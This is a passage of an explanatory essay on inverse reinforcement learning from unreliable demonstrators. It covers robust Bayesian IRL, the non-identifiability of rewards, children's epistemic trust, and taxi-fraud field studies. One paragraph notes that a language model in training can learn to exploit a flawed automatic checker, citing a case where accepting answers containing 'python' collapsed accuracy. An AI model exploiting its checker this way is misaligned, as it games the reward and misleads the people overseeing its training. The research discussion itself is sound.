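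A longer record for each driver helps a lot. Suppose every driver has a single α and makes many trips through the junction. The learner can then fit the honest drivers well and treat the others as choosing at random, or do the reverse. It picks whichever option fits more of the record. Honest drivers take A on 98% of trips, and this consistency gives them more weight than their numbers alone would. The learner fits the novices instead only once they make up about 84% of drivers, or the fraudsters once they make up about 65%. Below those shares, its estimate of the 4-minute gap is nearly right, whereas the ordinary fit is already badly off when 10% of drivers are misleading.

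*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) says more simply that the 2014 method needs a majority of expert demonstrations to identify the anomalous ones. That is exactly right when the misleading drivers take B as consistently as the honest ones take A, but drivers who choose less consistently are easier to outvote.

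A less ambitious alternative is to infer a single α for everybody. Choi and Kim (2014) did this in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on 1,861 trips by 20 San Francisco taxis. It predicted routes better than the other methods they tried, including one with α fixed at 1. At the junction, a learner of this kind could explain the two trips along B by a 4-minute gap and a fleet-wide α of about 0.35, or equally well by a 1.4-minute gap and an α of 1. Either way, it would treat the two drivers as just as reliable as the other eight.

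### The grid-world experiments

Zheng and colleagues first tested RBIRL in grid worlds, which are boards on which an agent moves from square to square, receives a penalty at each one and tries to reach an exit with the lowest total penalty. They drew the penalties at random and simulated many experts with the softmax rule. They drew α from a distribution with a mean of 0.1 for 10% of the trajectories (complete trips from start to exit) and from one with a mean of 0.9 for the rest. To make anomalous trips easier to detect, they had RBIRL infer one α per trajectory instead of one per action.

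They compared it with the same method using a Gaussian prior and with plain Bayesian IRL, which trusts everything equally. There were four measures:

- the squared error in the recovered rewards
- how highly the learned policy ranked the actions that were really best
- the average estimated reliability of the good trajectories, divided by that of the anomalous ones
- how well the estimates separated the two groups, scored as the chance that a random good trajectory gets a higher reliability than a random anomalous one

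RBIRL did best on all four. The Gaussian version also distinguished the two groups, but less well, and plain Bayesian IRL performed poorly throughout.

The first measure is the least informative, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour and, as Choi and Kim point out, two similar reward functions can lead to completely different behaviour. The ranking of actions avoids both problems, and RBIRL did best on that measure too.

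The comparison with the Gaussian doesn't quite test long tails either, because it can't separate the effect of the prior's shape from that of its width. Zheng and colleagues chose the Gaussian's width so that both priors had the same height at 0, which they say was for fairness, but this also made the Gaussian narrow. A Gaussian about 1.7 times as wide would have given an α below 0.1 the same 10% chance as the Laplace prior does. It might still have performed worse than the Laplace prior.

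More importantly for the two taxi drivers, the simulated agents behind the anomalous trajectories knew the true costs and pursued the true reward, only with a low α. At any α above 0, the softmax rule still gives the better action the higher probability. If one action is better by 10 units, a typical difference when costs have a standard deviation of 10, an agent with α = 0.1 picks it 73% of the time. The unreliable trajectories were therefore noisier versions of good behaviour, and on average they still favoured the better actions. By contrast, the novice and the fraudster both favour the worse road, the novice because of a wrong map and the fraudster because of a rival goal, and no agent in the grid worlds had either.

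The simulation also used the same formula as RBIRL, with the same kind of hidden reliability. This makes it a fair test of whether the inference works when its model of people is correct, but much weaker evidence of what happens when people mislead in some other way.

### The Shenzhen taxis

The second experiment used the Shenzhen taxi records from an area with about 500 road segments. Zheng and colleagues selected more than 3,000 trips and kept 15% for testing, none of them by vacant taxis. They built the training set themselves and made a tenth of it anomalous, using trips by vacant taxis and labelled detours.

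Nobody knows the true cost to drivers of using a Shenzhen road, so each method was scored by the probability it gave to what drivers did on the test trips. RBIRL's scores clustered around a negative log-likelihood of 0.04, which corresponds to an average probability of 96% for each observed action and was clearly better than the other two methods' scores. RBIRL was also the best at picking out vacant trips in another test, which used training sets from four different days. Changing β² between 0.5 and 4 made only a modest difference, although detection got worse at the high end, where the prior allows for fewer anomalies.

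The result shows that RBIRL can handle real anomalies of these two kinds at a rate of 10%, which is useful to know because real drivers don't follow the softmax formula exactly. Zheng and colleagues take it as showing that sparse noise is quite common in real routing data, but it can't show that, because they put the 10% there themselves.

Novices, the paper's first example of misleading demonstrators, don't appear among the labelled trips. Any novices in the data were driving passengers, so they were probably counted as reliable in both the training and test sets, and a method that predicted their mistakes would have scored better. The same goes for small frauds. The labellers marked trips that were "apparently detouring", and a driver who adds two minutes to an airport run would not have stood out. The detection scores don't help, because they measured only how well each method found vacant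 taxis, whose drivers were neither confused nor dishonest.

Neither experiment tests whether one device handles both inexperience and fraud. The real detours come closest to testing fraud, but the paper does not report their results separately.

### Rare and scattered errors

Treating both as noise should work when mistakes are few and differ from driver to driver. If one novice is wrong about A, another about a bridge and a third about a one-way street, most drivers still choose well at each place, so the learner doesn't need to know why a trip is unusual.

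The bachelor's thesis *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards* (Perdikis, 2023) suggests that scattered errors may not need a special method. Perdikis ran ordinary maximum entropy IRL, the method of Ziebart and colleagues, on 200 simulated trajectories in a 5-by-5 grid, and repeated each test 100 times. In one test, some trajectories had a wrong action at about half of all steps. The recovered reward always led to the goal, even when 80% of the trajectories had these errors.

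The errors had no consistent direction, so this result only appears to contradict the claim that good demonstrations must be in the majority. In an anomalous trajectory, about half the actions were the best ones, and the rest were divided among three wrong ones. When 80% of trajectories were anomalous, the best action still made up about 60% of the choices in each state (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). The right action therefore needs to remain the most common one in each state, which is possible even with many careless demonstrators. However, the grid was tiny, reaching the goal is an easy standard, and the recovered rewards were off by about 60% at the highest level of noise.

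Research on automatic checkers, which reward a language model during training when its answer passes a test, has reached a similar conclusion. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than how frequent they are. In one case, flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a model's final score on a maths test only from 75.85% to 72.02%. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. As with the taxi drivers, errors that cancel out do far less damage than errors that repeat. The parallel is loose, because a model in training can learn to exploit a flaw in its checker, whereas the taxi drivers do not respond to the learner.

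### Shared errors

Perdikis also tested a bias shared by all demonstrators. The simulation changed the probabilities of some randomly chosen actions and then generated all 200 trajectories from the altered policy. Some of the recovered rewards failed to lead to the goal even when each action had only a 5% chance of being altered. With independent random errors, there were no failures until 70% of actions were random, and then only in 2 of 100 runs. Small errors in the wrong places did more harm than large ones spread over the board, even though the shared bias changed the recovered rewards less than the other kinds of noise did, by at most about 35%.

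Novices are likely to share mistakes, since they may have learned from the same outdated map or all heard that A is always jammed. Fraudsters share an incentive, so they tend to prefer the same long roads. In either case, the errors at a given junction favor the same road, and RBIRL cannot represent this. Its α runs from 0 to 1, and at 0 the driver chooses at random. Even with the true travel times, no α in this range produces a driver who takes the worse of two roads more than half the time.

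*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) states that if the softmax model can't explain what people do when the reward is known, it can't be used to infer the reward from what they do. RBIRL avoids the worst of this problem by ignoring the people it can't explain, but that only works while it has enough other people to learn from.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with systematic biases, such as overestimating their control over random events or the chance of a good outcome. These biases are false beliefs, much like a novice's. A learner that treated these people as merely noisy sometimes ended up with a worse estimate of the reward than it had before seeing any behaviour. Assuming the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength, worked better than assuming noise. The paper tested the ordinary noise model and not RBIRL, which could at least have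 treated such people as less reliable. But when everyone has the same bias, there is no reliable group to compare them with.

Choi and Kim had a similar problem with their fleet-wide α. It did best when simulated experts picked at random among all the actions within some margin of the best one. When the experts planned only a few steps ahead, none of the methods produced better behaviour than the experts'. Choi and Kim attribute this to the methods' assumption that people err at a constant level, while these experts acted optimally up to a point and randomly beyond it.

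Human raters can also share errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under similar conditions will lean the same way on the same kinds of prompts, and that a reward model will learn this bias as if it were a real preference. In its example, the preference for one of two equally good answers rises from 50% to 53%. No individual judgement would look anomalous, so outlier detection would find nothing to remove.

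The choice between one α per action and one per trajectory matters here too. If a novice makes a trip with 20 turns, each as clear a choice as the one at the junction, and gets 19 right, the trip as a whole favours α = 1 over α = 0.1 by more than 500 to 1, so the wrong turn counts in full. A separate α for that turn would let the learner discount it while keeping the rest. A shared α is better for a driver who is unreliable throughout, because it pools the evidence. Zheng and colleagues' model allows for either, but their experiments used only one α per trajectory, which suits a novice who knows most of the city poorly.

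### How rare are misleading demonstrations?

The approach depends on misleading data being rare. As evidence that it is, Zheng and colleagues cite a 2011 taxi study by Zhang and colleagues. *Real time anomalous trajectory detection and analysis*, a later study in the same line of work, found that about 0.44 million of 7.35 million trips in Hangzhou (6%) were anomalous, which seems to fit the assumption comfortably.

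These methods define an anomaly partly by its rarity. The method behind the Hangzhou figure, described in *iBOAT*, compares each trip with the routes that earlier drivers normally took between the same places and flags the parts that few of them followed. A detour that most drivers take would count as normal. The 6% figure therefore measures how often drivers do something unusual, and is only an indirect guide to how often they mislead.

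In other data, misleading judgements are common. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human preferences contradicted the true reward in 60% of cases in one simulated robot-hand task and 55% in another. The raters may have been judging something reasonable that the reward left out. But if that reward is the learner's target, most of the preferences are misleading, and a method that trusts the majority will do worse than chance.

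Misleading trips can be the majority at some junctions even when they are rare overall. Suppose there are 1,000 trips, 20 at each of 50 junctions, and 100 of them (10%) are misleading. If the misleading trips are spread evenly, each junction has 2, and the 18 sound trips easily outweigh them. If they are concentrated at five junctions, say around an airport where drivers pick up visitors who don't know the city, every trip at those five is misleading. RBIRL would probably do well in the first case, but in the second it would learn the wrong costs for those five junctions with complete confidence. It also offers no guarantee against an adversary who chooses where to put the misleading trips.

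Zheng and colleagues suggest using the estimated reliabilities to detect fraudulent taxi drivers. A low α is a reason to investigate a driver, provided that most of the others are reliable. But at the junction, the best-fitting α is 0 for both the novice's trips and the fraudster's, so someone who acted on these estimates would accuse both drivers of fraud.

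## Can behaviour alone show which of the two is at work?

Strictly speaking, behaviour alone cannot show whether inexperience or fraud is at work. Even someone who knew exactly what a driver would do at every junction in the city could not work out what the driver wanted without assuming something about how the driver chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

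They describe a person with two parts. The reward function R stands for what the person wants. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it holds everything about how well or badly the person pursues the reward, including biases and false beliefs. The learner sees only the policy π. A planner and a reward function are "compatible" with that policy, and so could explain it, if

p(R) = π

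A fraudulent driver has a sound planner but a reward function other than the task reward, while an inexperienced driver has the task reward but a faulty planner. Telling the two apart means working out how the driver's policy divides into a planner and a reward function.

### One detour, four explanations

Take a driver who always picks route B, which needs 14 minutes, over route A, which needs 10. Any of these drivers would do that:

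- one who wants long trips and knows the roads
- one who wants short trips but has a map with the two times swapped
- one who wants short trips, has a correct map and always does the opposite of what it recommends
- one who wants nothing in particular and takes B regardless

The driver who wants long trips is the fraudster, and the one with the swapped map is the novice. The other two are odd, but the record does not rule them out.

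Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

This is worse than the ambiguity in the earlier bridge example, where two sets of road costs produced the same routes. A learner could resolve that ambiguity by watching a perfectly rational driver in enough different road networks. If the driver's rationality is also unknown, more networks don't help, because there is always another planner that fits them all. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a machine does if it has to act anyway, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function it can't rule out.

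### Why simplicity doesn't choose the right one

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do, does not reliably identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They show that some wrong explanations are close to the right one in simplicity.

One rival reverses everything. For any planner p, define its opposite −p as the planner that treats each reward function as if it were the negative:

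−p(R) = p(−R)

Negating both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged, since −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The two explanations differ only by two minus signs, so their programs are nearly the same length. A preference for short programs therefore can't distinguish a driver who wants long trips and is good at producing them from one who wants short trips but consistently does the opposite.

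Other rivals are simple because they explain nothing. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always outputs π. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for everything else, with a planner that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward. Any compatible explanation must contain enough information to compute π, so none can be much simpler than π, and each of these rivals needs only a few lines of code beyond it.

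Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would call reasonable is much more complex than these rivals, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. A full account of human bias, they point out, would have to explain why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is less convincing. The reasonable account is complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program for producing that behaviour might well include something like real beliefs and desires. The tie between R and −R doesn't depend on the conjecture, though.

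Ties like this matter for reward functions, because a machine that adopts −R will try to bring about the opposite of what a machine with R would. The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics, where it doesn't matter which of two theories people use if both will always make the same predictions.

### A belief and a motive that cancel out

One of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples is similar to the taxi problem. Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one particular pair of cards could beat her hand. Bob is unlikely to hold that pair, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet.

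Perhaps Alice wants the money and believes, based on the odds, that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and believes, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. Her beliefs and motives differ between the two explanations, but both lead to the same behaviour. The novice and the fraudster at the junction can also behave identically despite differing in both belief and motive.

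Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking, if possible, at how Alice reaches her decision. If Alice is human, they say, one would watch her in other situations, such as when she knows Bob's hand. Her belief is then no longer in doubt, so her actions reveal her motive. They add that even this depends on a great many assumptions about people.

### Assumptions that help

People constantly judge each other's motives and often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions because they are partly about what counts as acting sensibly.

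In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to find out how few assumptions are needed. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That isn't enough, because the reversed planner with the reversed rewards still fits every task. They then also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

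In the second approach, a neural network learns to plan as the person does on tasks where the reward is known. The learner then freezes the network and searches for the rewards that would make it reproduce the person's behaviour on other tasks. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned inaccurately, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts this two-step method with the case that Armstrong and Mindermann analysed, in which the learner must infer planner and reward together from a single stream of data.

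A task with a known reward might be a taxi driver's trip home after a shift, when nobody is paying and the driver presumably wants to get home quickly. A novice who thinks B is quicker will take it, whereas a fraudster will take A. Assuming that the driver is close to optimal is much less useful. It rules out a driver who always does the opposite of what the map recommends, but it also favours the fraudster over the novice, because the fraudster is close to optimal for a different reward.

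Economists have reached similar conclusions. Rawat and Rust explain that behaviour alone does not determine both rewards and beliefs, and that knowing the reward helps to identify the beliefs. They also report that observing people in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward up to a constant. But this requires the learner to already have the right model of how people choose, and a learner trying to tell a novice from a fraudster lacks that model.

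Even when an agent is competent and its goal is known, its past behaviour may not show what it would do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that correctly predicts how each of two treatments affects patients. They ask which treatment it would choose if a second drug held patients' blood pressure at one level. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the AI has done so far but imply opposite choices. On a scale from −1 to 1, past behaviour narrows the advantage the AI sees in one treatment only to between −0.4 and 0.8, so it could choose either. Changing the situation and watching what the agent does would often be more informative than collecting more of the same behaviour.

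### A model of knowledge and helpfulness

Children face a version of this problem whenever an adult tells them something false, because the adult could be mistaken or lying, and the two call for different responses. Hunter (2014), in *Belief Revision and Trust*, gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient that she has a throat infection and that the jewel in her necklace isn't a diamond. A sensible patient believes the diagnosis and ignores the remark about the jewel. Hunter's formal model covers distrust based on a lack of expertise, and he notes that deceit would need a different approach. One reason is that a liar's statements can still be informative. If there are only two possibilities and a knowledgeable person always lies, the truth is whichever one they deny.

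Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, put both reasons for distrust into one model. An informant gives a label ℓ for an object whose correct label is s. The informant is either knowledgeable (k = 1) or not (k = 0), and either helpful (h = 1) or trying to mislead (h = −1). The learner infers all three unknowns together by Bayes' theorem:

P(s,k,h|ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ|s,k,h) × P(s) × P(k) × P(h)

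Between the truth and the label stands the informant's belief b, which the learner can't see and has to average over:

P(ℓ|s,k,h) = sum over b of P(ℓ|b,h) × P(b|k,s)

Knowledge determines the belief. A knowledgeable informant always believes the truth, and an ignorant one believes any of the n possible labels with probability 1/n. Helpfulness determines what the informant does with the belief:

P(ℓ|b,h) ∝ P(b|ℓ,h)^h

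Helpful informants (h = 1) favour labels that lead the learner to share their belief, so they usually say what they believe. The negative exponent makes unhelpful informants (h = −1) favour labels that lead the learner away from their belief, so they usually say something else.

The structure resembles the one used earlier for drivers, with s, b and ℓ in place of the task, believed and pursued rewards.

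### The children's experiments

Shafto and colleagues compared the model with four sets of experiments that other researchers had run on children aged three and four:

- Two people named familiar objects, one more accurately than the other, and the children said which of them they would ask about a new object.
- The children chose between their own preschool teacher and a stranger, before and after seeing one of them name familiar objects wrongly.
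- Three people out of four agreed on which new object had a certain name.
- A puppet looked under two cups and pointed to the one that supposedly hid a sweet, after an adult had warned the children that it always told lies.

Four-year-olds preferred accurate informants, stopped relying on a teacher who made mistakes, and sided with the majority. About 77% of the time, they chose the cup that the lying puppet hadn't pointed to. The model's predictions correlated with the children's choices at 0.82. The model fit best when it assumed that children start with a probability of 0.6 that an informant is knowledgeable and 0.6 that the informant is helpful.

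Three-year-olds behaved much like four-year-olds in the other experiments, though less decisively. But they went on trusting the puppet after the warning. The model reproduces this if three-year-olds start with a probability of 0.9 that people are helpful and hold to it more firmly. Shafto and colleagues conclude that how much children expect people to be helpful may change between the ages of three and four. They acknowledge that three-year-olds might not have understood the word "liar".

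The fit is weaker support for this than it looks. Shafto and colleagues fixed the three-year-olds' expectation about knowledge at the four-year-olds' value and fitted only their expectation about helpfulness, so the fit could not have shown a change in the first. In the puppet experiment, an adult told the children about the deceit, so they didn't have to detect it from behaviour. The researchers therefore set the model's expectations for that experiment by hand.

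Eaves and Shafto (2016) removed the first of these weaknesses in *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust*. They covered 11 studies with 24 conditions and participants from eight months old to adulthood, and let expectations about both knowledge and helpfulness vary. Expectations about helpfulness again changed with age, becoming less rigidly favourable between 18 months and five and a half years, while expectations about knowledge barely changed. Eaves and Shafto attribute this partly to including studies designed to show how children come to understand deception.

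One of those studies, by Couillard and Woodward, did require children to detect deceit for themselves. An adult hid a sticker under one of two cups and then pointed to the empty one, ten times in a row. She knew where the sticker was because she had hidden it, so a single wrong point should have been enough to show that she wasn't trying to help. The younger children, aged about three years and three months, were fooled more often than those close to four. They did far better when she put a marker on the empty cup instead of pointing at it, perhaps because children strongly associate pointing with help.

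### Five wrong answers in a row

Usually nobody has watched the informant hide the sticker, and knowledge and intent are both in doubt. Eaves and Shafto use a simplified rule that makes this case easy to calculate. Helpful informants always say what they believe, and unhelpful ones pick at random among the other options. Suppose that an informant's traits stay the same throughout and that each favourable trait has a prior probability of 0.6. Before any evidence, the possibilities are:

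- knowledgeable and helpful: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- knowledgeable and unhelpful: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- ignorant, whether helpful or not: 0.4

Now the informant answers five questions, each with two options, and gets them all wrong. Someone knowledgeable and helpful would never do this, and someone knowledgeable and unhelpful always would. An ignorant informant gets each answer wrong half the time, so five in a row have probability 1/32. The probability that the informant is a knowing deceiver is therefore

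0.24 / (0.24 + 0.4 × 1/32) ≈ 0.95

With four options per question, an ignorant informant is wrong three times in four, and five wrong answers are much less surprising. The same calculation gives

0.24 / (0.24 + 0.4 × (3/4)⁵) ≈ 0.72

and it would take about twelve wrong answers to reach 95%. In both cases, the learner becomes suspicious because the informant is doing worse than chance, and in this model only someone who knows the right answer can reliably avoid it.

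Eaves and Shafto point out that the learner cannot use the calculation to infer an ignorant informant's intentions. Someone who is guessing is wrong equally often whether they pass on the guess or deliberately say something else. If the learner decides that an informant is ignorant, the probability that the informant means well stays at 0.6.

The simplified rule is also far too lenient towards an imperfect liar. Under it, a knowing deceiver never gives a right answer, so one right answer among a hundred wrong ones proves that the informant is ignorant. The fraudulent driver at the junction, who takes B on 88% of trips, has about a 47% chance of taking A at least once in five trips and so escaping suspicion. The full model allows for exceptions better because an informant in it can be helpful on one occasion and not on another. Shafto and colleagues leave the case of a deceiver who tells the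 truth in order to deceive for later work.

### The novice who is always wrong

A bigger problem for the taxi case is that it assumes ignorant people guess afresh each time, when real novices act on their beliefs. The novice who thinks A takes 15 minutes chooses the slower road on 73% of trips, which is reliably worse than chance and requires no knowledge.

Suppose that the five questions are the same question asked five times, as when a driver passes the same junction every day. An ignorant informant now forms one belief at random and keeps it. Half of these informants will be wrong every time, so the probability of five wrong answers is 1/2 instead of 1/32. The probability of a knowing deceiver drops from 95% to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.4 × 1/2), or about 55%. It was already 55% after the first wrong answer, and repeating the question doesn't change it.

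| Wrong answers in a row | Two options, new guess each time | Four options, new guess each time | Two options, one fixed belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 44% | 55% |
| 3 | 83% | 59% | 55% |
| 5 | 95% | 72% | 55% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 91% | 55% |

Looking at different junctions helps if the novice's beliefs about them are independent, since each wrong turn is then separate evidence. But a novice with an outdated map could make wrong turns all over the city. Comparing drivers has the same weakness. Eaves and Shafto calculate that if three unreliable informants each pick one of three objects at random, the probability that all three agree four times running is 1 in 6,561. They add that this would not hold for a popular false belief, such as the one people once shared that the Earth was flat.

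A slightly more mistaken novice would behave exactly like the fraudster at the junction. A novice who thinks A takes 16 minutes sees B as 2 minutes better, just as the fraudster does after counting the fare, and both take B on 88% of trips. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general result that covers this case. If two possible worlds produce the same records but call for different actions, the probabilities that a method relying only on the records chooses correctly in each world add up to at most 1. The method is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds. A million more trips would not change this. The paper also notes that reliable statements from the person, interventions, or well-founded limits on which worlds are possible can resolve the ambiguity.

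Statements are the easiest of these to get and to fake. *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration*, by Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues, reports experiments in which informants said which of two blocks was better at making a machine play music, and the machine then showed they were wrong. Adults were more willing to trust an informant again if the informant had admitted to guessing than if the informant had sounded certain. Four-year-olds seemed to consider only past accuracy, and three-year-olds made little use even of that. An honest novice's admission of uncertainty is useful evidence, but a fraudulent driver can also say "I thought this way was quicker".

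### Evidence that could separate them

Interventions are more promising, because a novice's detours depend on a belief and a fraudster's depend on a payoff. Changing only the belief or only the payoff should therefore affect only one of the drivers. The table gives the share of trips on which each would take B, for the novice who thinks A takes 15 minutes and the fraudster whose extra fare is worth 6 minutes of driving.

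| Situation | Novice | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trip on the meter | 73% | 88% |
| Someone has told the driver the true times | 2% | 88% |
| Fixed fare | 73% | 2% |
| Inspector on board, expected fine equal to the extra fare | 73% | 2% |
| Bonus that triples the value of each minute saved | 95% | 0.2% |

A novice may improve with practice, because experience can correct a false belief, while a fraudster has no false belief to correct. Suppose the novice's figure of 15 minutes comes from a single drive during roadworks, and the novice averages all the drives along A so far. One normal drive of 10 minutes lowers the estimate to 12.5 minutes and the share of trips along B from 73% to 18%. A second normal drive lowers the share to 9%. The fraudster stays at 88%, or gets worse after learning which detours pay best.

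However, a novice who avoids route A learns nothing about it. Someone who thought it took 20 minutes would try it only about once in 400 trips, so a lack of improvement isn't good evidence of fraud unless the driver has had feedback. Telling the driver the true times provides that feedback. This works best if done routinely, say through a navigation app, because a fraudster who gets a message specifically about route A may realise that someone has noticed.

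**Profitable errors.** A fraudster has a reason to favour errors that bring in money, and a novice doesn't. But when the fare grows with the length of the trip, every honest mistake about the quickest route also earns the driver more, so a metered driver's profit from detours is weak evidence of fraud. It is more useful to compare trips where the same detour raises the fare with trips where it doesn't.

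Trips with a fixed fare can help distinguish fraud from inexperience. A single metered trip along B favours fraud over inexperience by a factor of only 1.2. When the fare is fixed, one trip along A favours fraud by a factor of about 3.7 and five in a row by about 650, while one trip along B favours inexperience by about 41. If a shop on route B is paying the driver, a fixed fare makes no difference, and the comparison must be with trips made while the shop is closed.

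**Behaviour may change when someone is watching or when the stakes change.** A fraudster has reason to expect a fine for taking route B, but a novice who thinks B is quicker does not, and an inspector in the back seat doesn't change what the novice believes about the roads. Honest drivers may also concentrate harder or check a map when someone is watching, so a change under observation doesn't prove dishonesty. Field experiments with taxi drivers face the same difficulty.

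Raising the stakes is a more distinctive test, because it can change the two drivers' choices in opposite ways. With a bonus for quick trips, the fraudster loses more by taking B than the fare brings in, and nearly always takes A. The novice tries harder to be quick, so he mistakenly takes B more often, on 95% of trips instead of 73%. This prediction also fails if the bonus persuades the novice to look up the route.

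Eaves and Shafto discuss a further clue, the size of the error. In a study by Einav and Robinson, six- and seven-year-olds preferred an informant whose mistakes were close to the truth, such as calling a tiger a lion, to one whose mistakes were wild. Four- and five-year-olds showed no preference. Eaves and Shafto's model treats near misses as a sign of honest ignorance and wild errors as a sign of intent to mislead. This clue would catch only a careless fraudster, since a careful one will choose detours that a novice could plausibly take.

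All these tests assume that a driver's knowledge of the roads doesn't change with the payoff, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Someone determined to defend a suspect could say that the driver forgets the quick route whenever the meter is running. No record of behaviour could refute that, but few people would accept it.

A fraudster who knows about the tests can imitate a novice by taking B on fixed-fare trips too. Each detour adds 4 minutes to the trip and earns a fare worth 6 minutes on metered trips but nothing on fixed-fare trips, so the imitation is profitable as long as fewer than a third of the driver's trips have fixed fares.

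## What have studies of taxi drivers and paid data workers found?

Economists have tried interventions of this kind on real taxi drivers. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) report an experiment in Athens that varied only the passenger, not the fare or the drivers' knowledge.

### The same ride with three passengers

Three men in their late twenties took 174 taxi rides on 15 routes in July 2010. On each trip, all three travelled from the same taxi stand to the same destination, getting into separate taxis about a minute and a half apart. One played a local, who named the destination in Greek and said nothing else. Another played a Greek visitor, who also asked whether the driver knew the address and said he was not familiar with the city. The third played a foreigner, who said the same things as the visitor, but in English. The men swapped roles, set off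 in random order and carried GPS loggers that recorded the whole route.

This design isolates fraud because a driver who doesn't know the roads is as likely to pick up the local as the foreigner, so honest mistakes should lengthen all three rides by the same amount on average. If passengers who seem lost get longer rides, the drivers must be responding to the passenger. The experimenters also chose destinations that were easy to find. When a driver asked which way to go, they let the driver choose, so the local could not get a shorter ride by giving directions.

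| Passenger | Extra distance over the shortest route | Average duration | Rides with overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 5% | 21 min 17 s | 5% |
| Greek visitor | 10% | 21 min 38 s | 9% |
| Foreigner | 10% | 22 min 11 s | 19% |

Passengers who admitted they didn't know the city got detours twice as long as locals did. Even if drivers' ignorance of the best route explains all of the extra distance on locals' rides, it can explain only half of it on the other passengers' rides. The true share is probably smaller, since some drivers may cheat locals too, and others may take a longer route to avoid traffic.

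The overcharging fits fraud even better. Taxi tariffs are the same all over Greece, so a Greek visitor should know them as well as an Athenian does, while a foreigner probably won't. Drivers took both visitors on equally long detours but overcharged the foreigner about twice as often, although this difference is only borderline significant. A driver who was confused about the tariff would have overcharged everyone alike. In the 19 cases of overcharging, drivers invented a surcharge in 12, used the night tariff by day in six, and never turned on the meter in one.

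On 45% of rides, drivers took a detour that added at least 5% to the shortest route, and on 11% they overcharged. Balafoutas and colleagues point out that a driver can always excuse a detour by claiming to have been avoiding traffic, but has no such excuse for a false surcharge. If this explains the difference, drivers prefer the kind of fraud that looks most like an honest mistake, which is also the kind a learner would find hardest to recognise.

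The sample later doubled to 348 rides by five experimenters. *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) describes the same pattern in both detours and overcharging, and adds that most of the drivers were honest. In the smaller sample, drivers took passengers in suits on longer detours than those with backpacks, but when Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) published the study under its original title, they reported that passengers' income seemed to have no effect on fraud.

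A passenger who seems to know the way might also make an honest but lazy driver concentrate, so some of the difference in detours could come from effort rather than fraud. But laziness does not explain invented surcharges well. The larger limitation is that the experiment measures fraud only across drivers as a group. Athens had about 14,000 taxis, so almost no driver can have appeared twice, and one long ride with a foreigner does not show whether the driver was cheating or lost.

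The harm to a machine trained on such rides would depend on what it was learning. The strangers' rides lasted less than a minute longer on average, which was not a significant difference, so estimates of travel time would be only slightly affected. Estimates of distance or fare would be further off. The detours also don't look much like the sparse noise that Zheng and colleagues assumed, since nearly half of the rides in Athens were slightly bad.

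### With and without the meter

New York's taxi fares provide the fixed-fare test from the previous section. Most trips run on the meter, but in 2016 a taxi between Manhattan and JFK airport charged a flat $52. Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi (2019), in *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?*, compared taxi routes with those of Uber drivers, whose passengers can follow the route on their phones, rate the driver and complain easily. They write the distance of a trip as

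d = d₀ × (a + x + ε)

where d₀ is the length of the best route at that moment and ε is luck. The driver's ability is a, which equals 1 for someone who navigates perfectly and is higher for everyone else. The deliberate detour is x. A novice therefore has a high a, and a fraudster a high x.

Nobody records d₀, which changes with traffic and road closures. Liu and colleagues therefore matched each taxi trip to an Uber trip that began on the same street, in the same direction, within 15 minutes, and ended at the same place. Both drivers then had the same best route and so the same d₀, which cancels when one driver's distance is divided by the other's. The matching produced 90,431 pairs from the first half of 2016.

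On short trips within Manhattan, where a detour earns the driver little and the next passenger is usually close by, taxis and Ubers drove almost the same distance. On metered airport trips, nearly all of them to or from LaGuardia, taxis drove 8% farther than matched Ubers. The excess was 7% when the matched Uber passenger was a New Yorker and 8.9% otherwise, though the Uber passenger's residence is only a rough guide to the taxi passenger's. On flat-fare trips to and from JFK, the excess was only 0.9%, and it shrank further with added controls.

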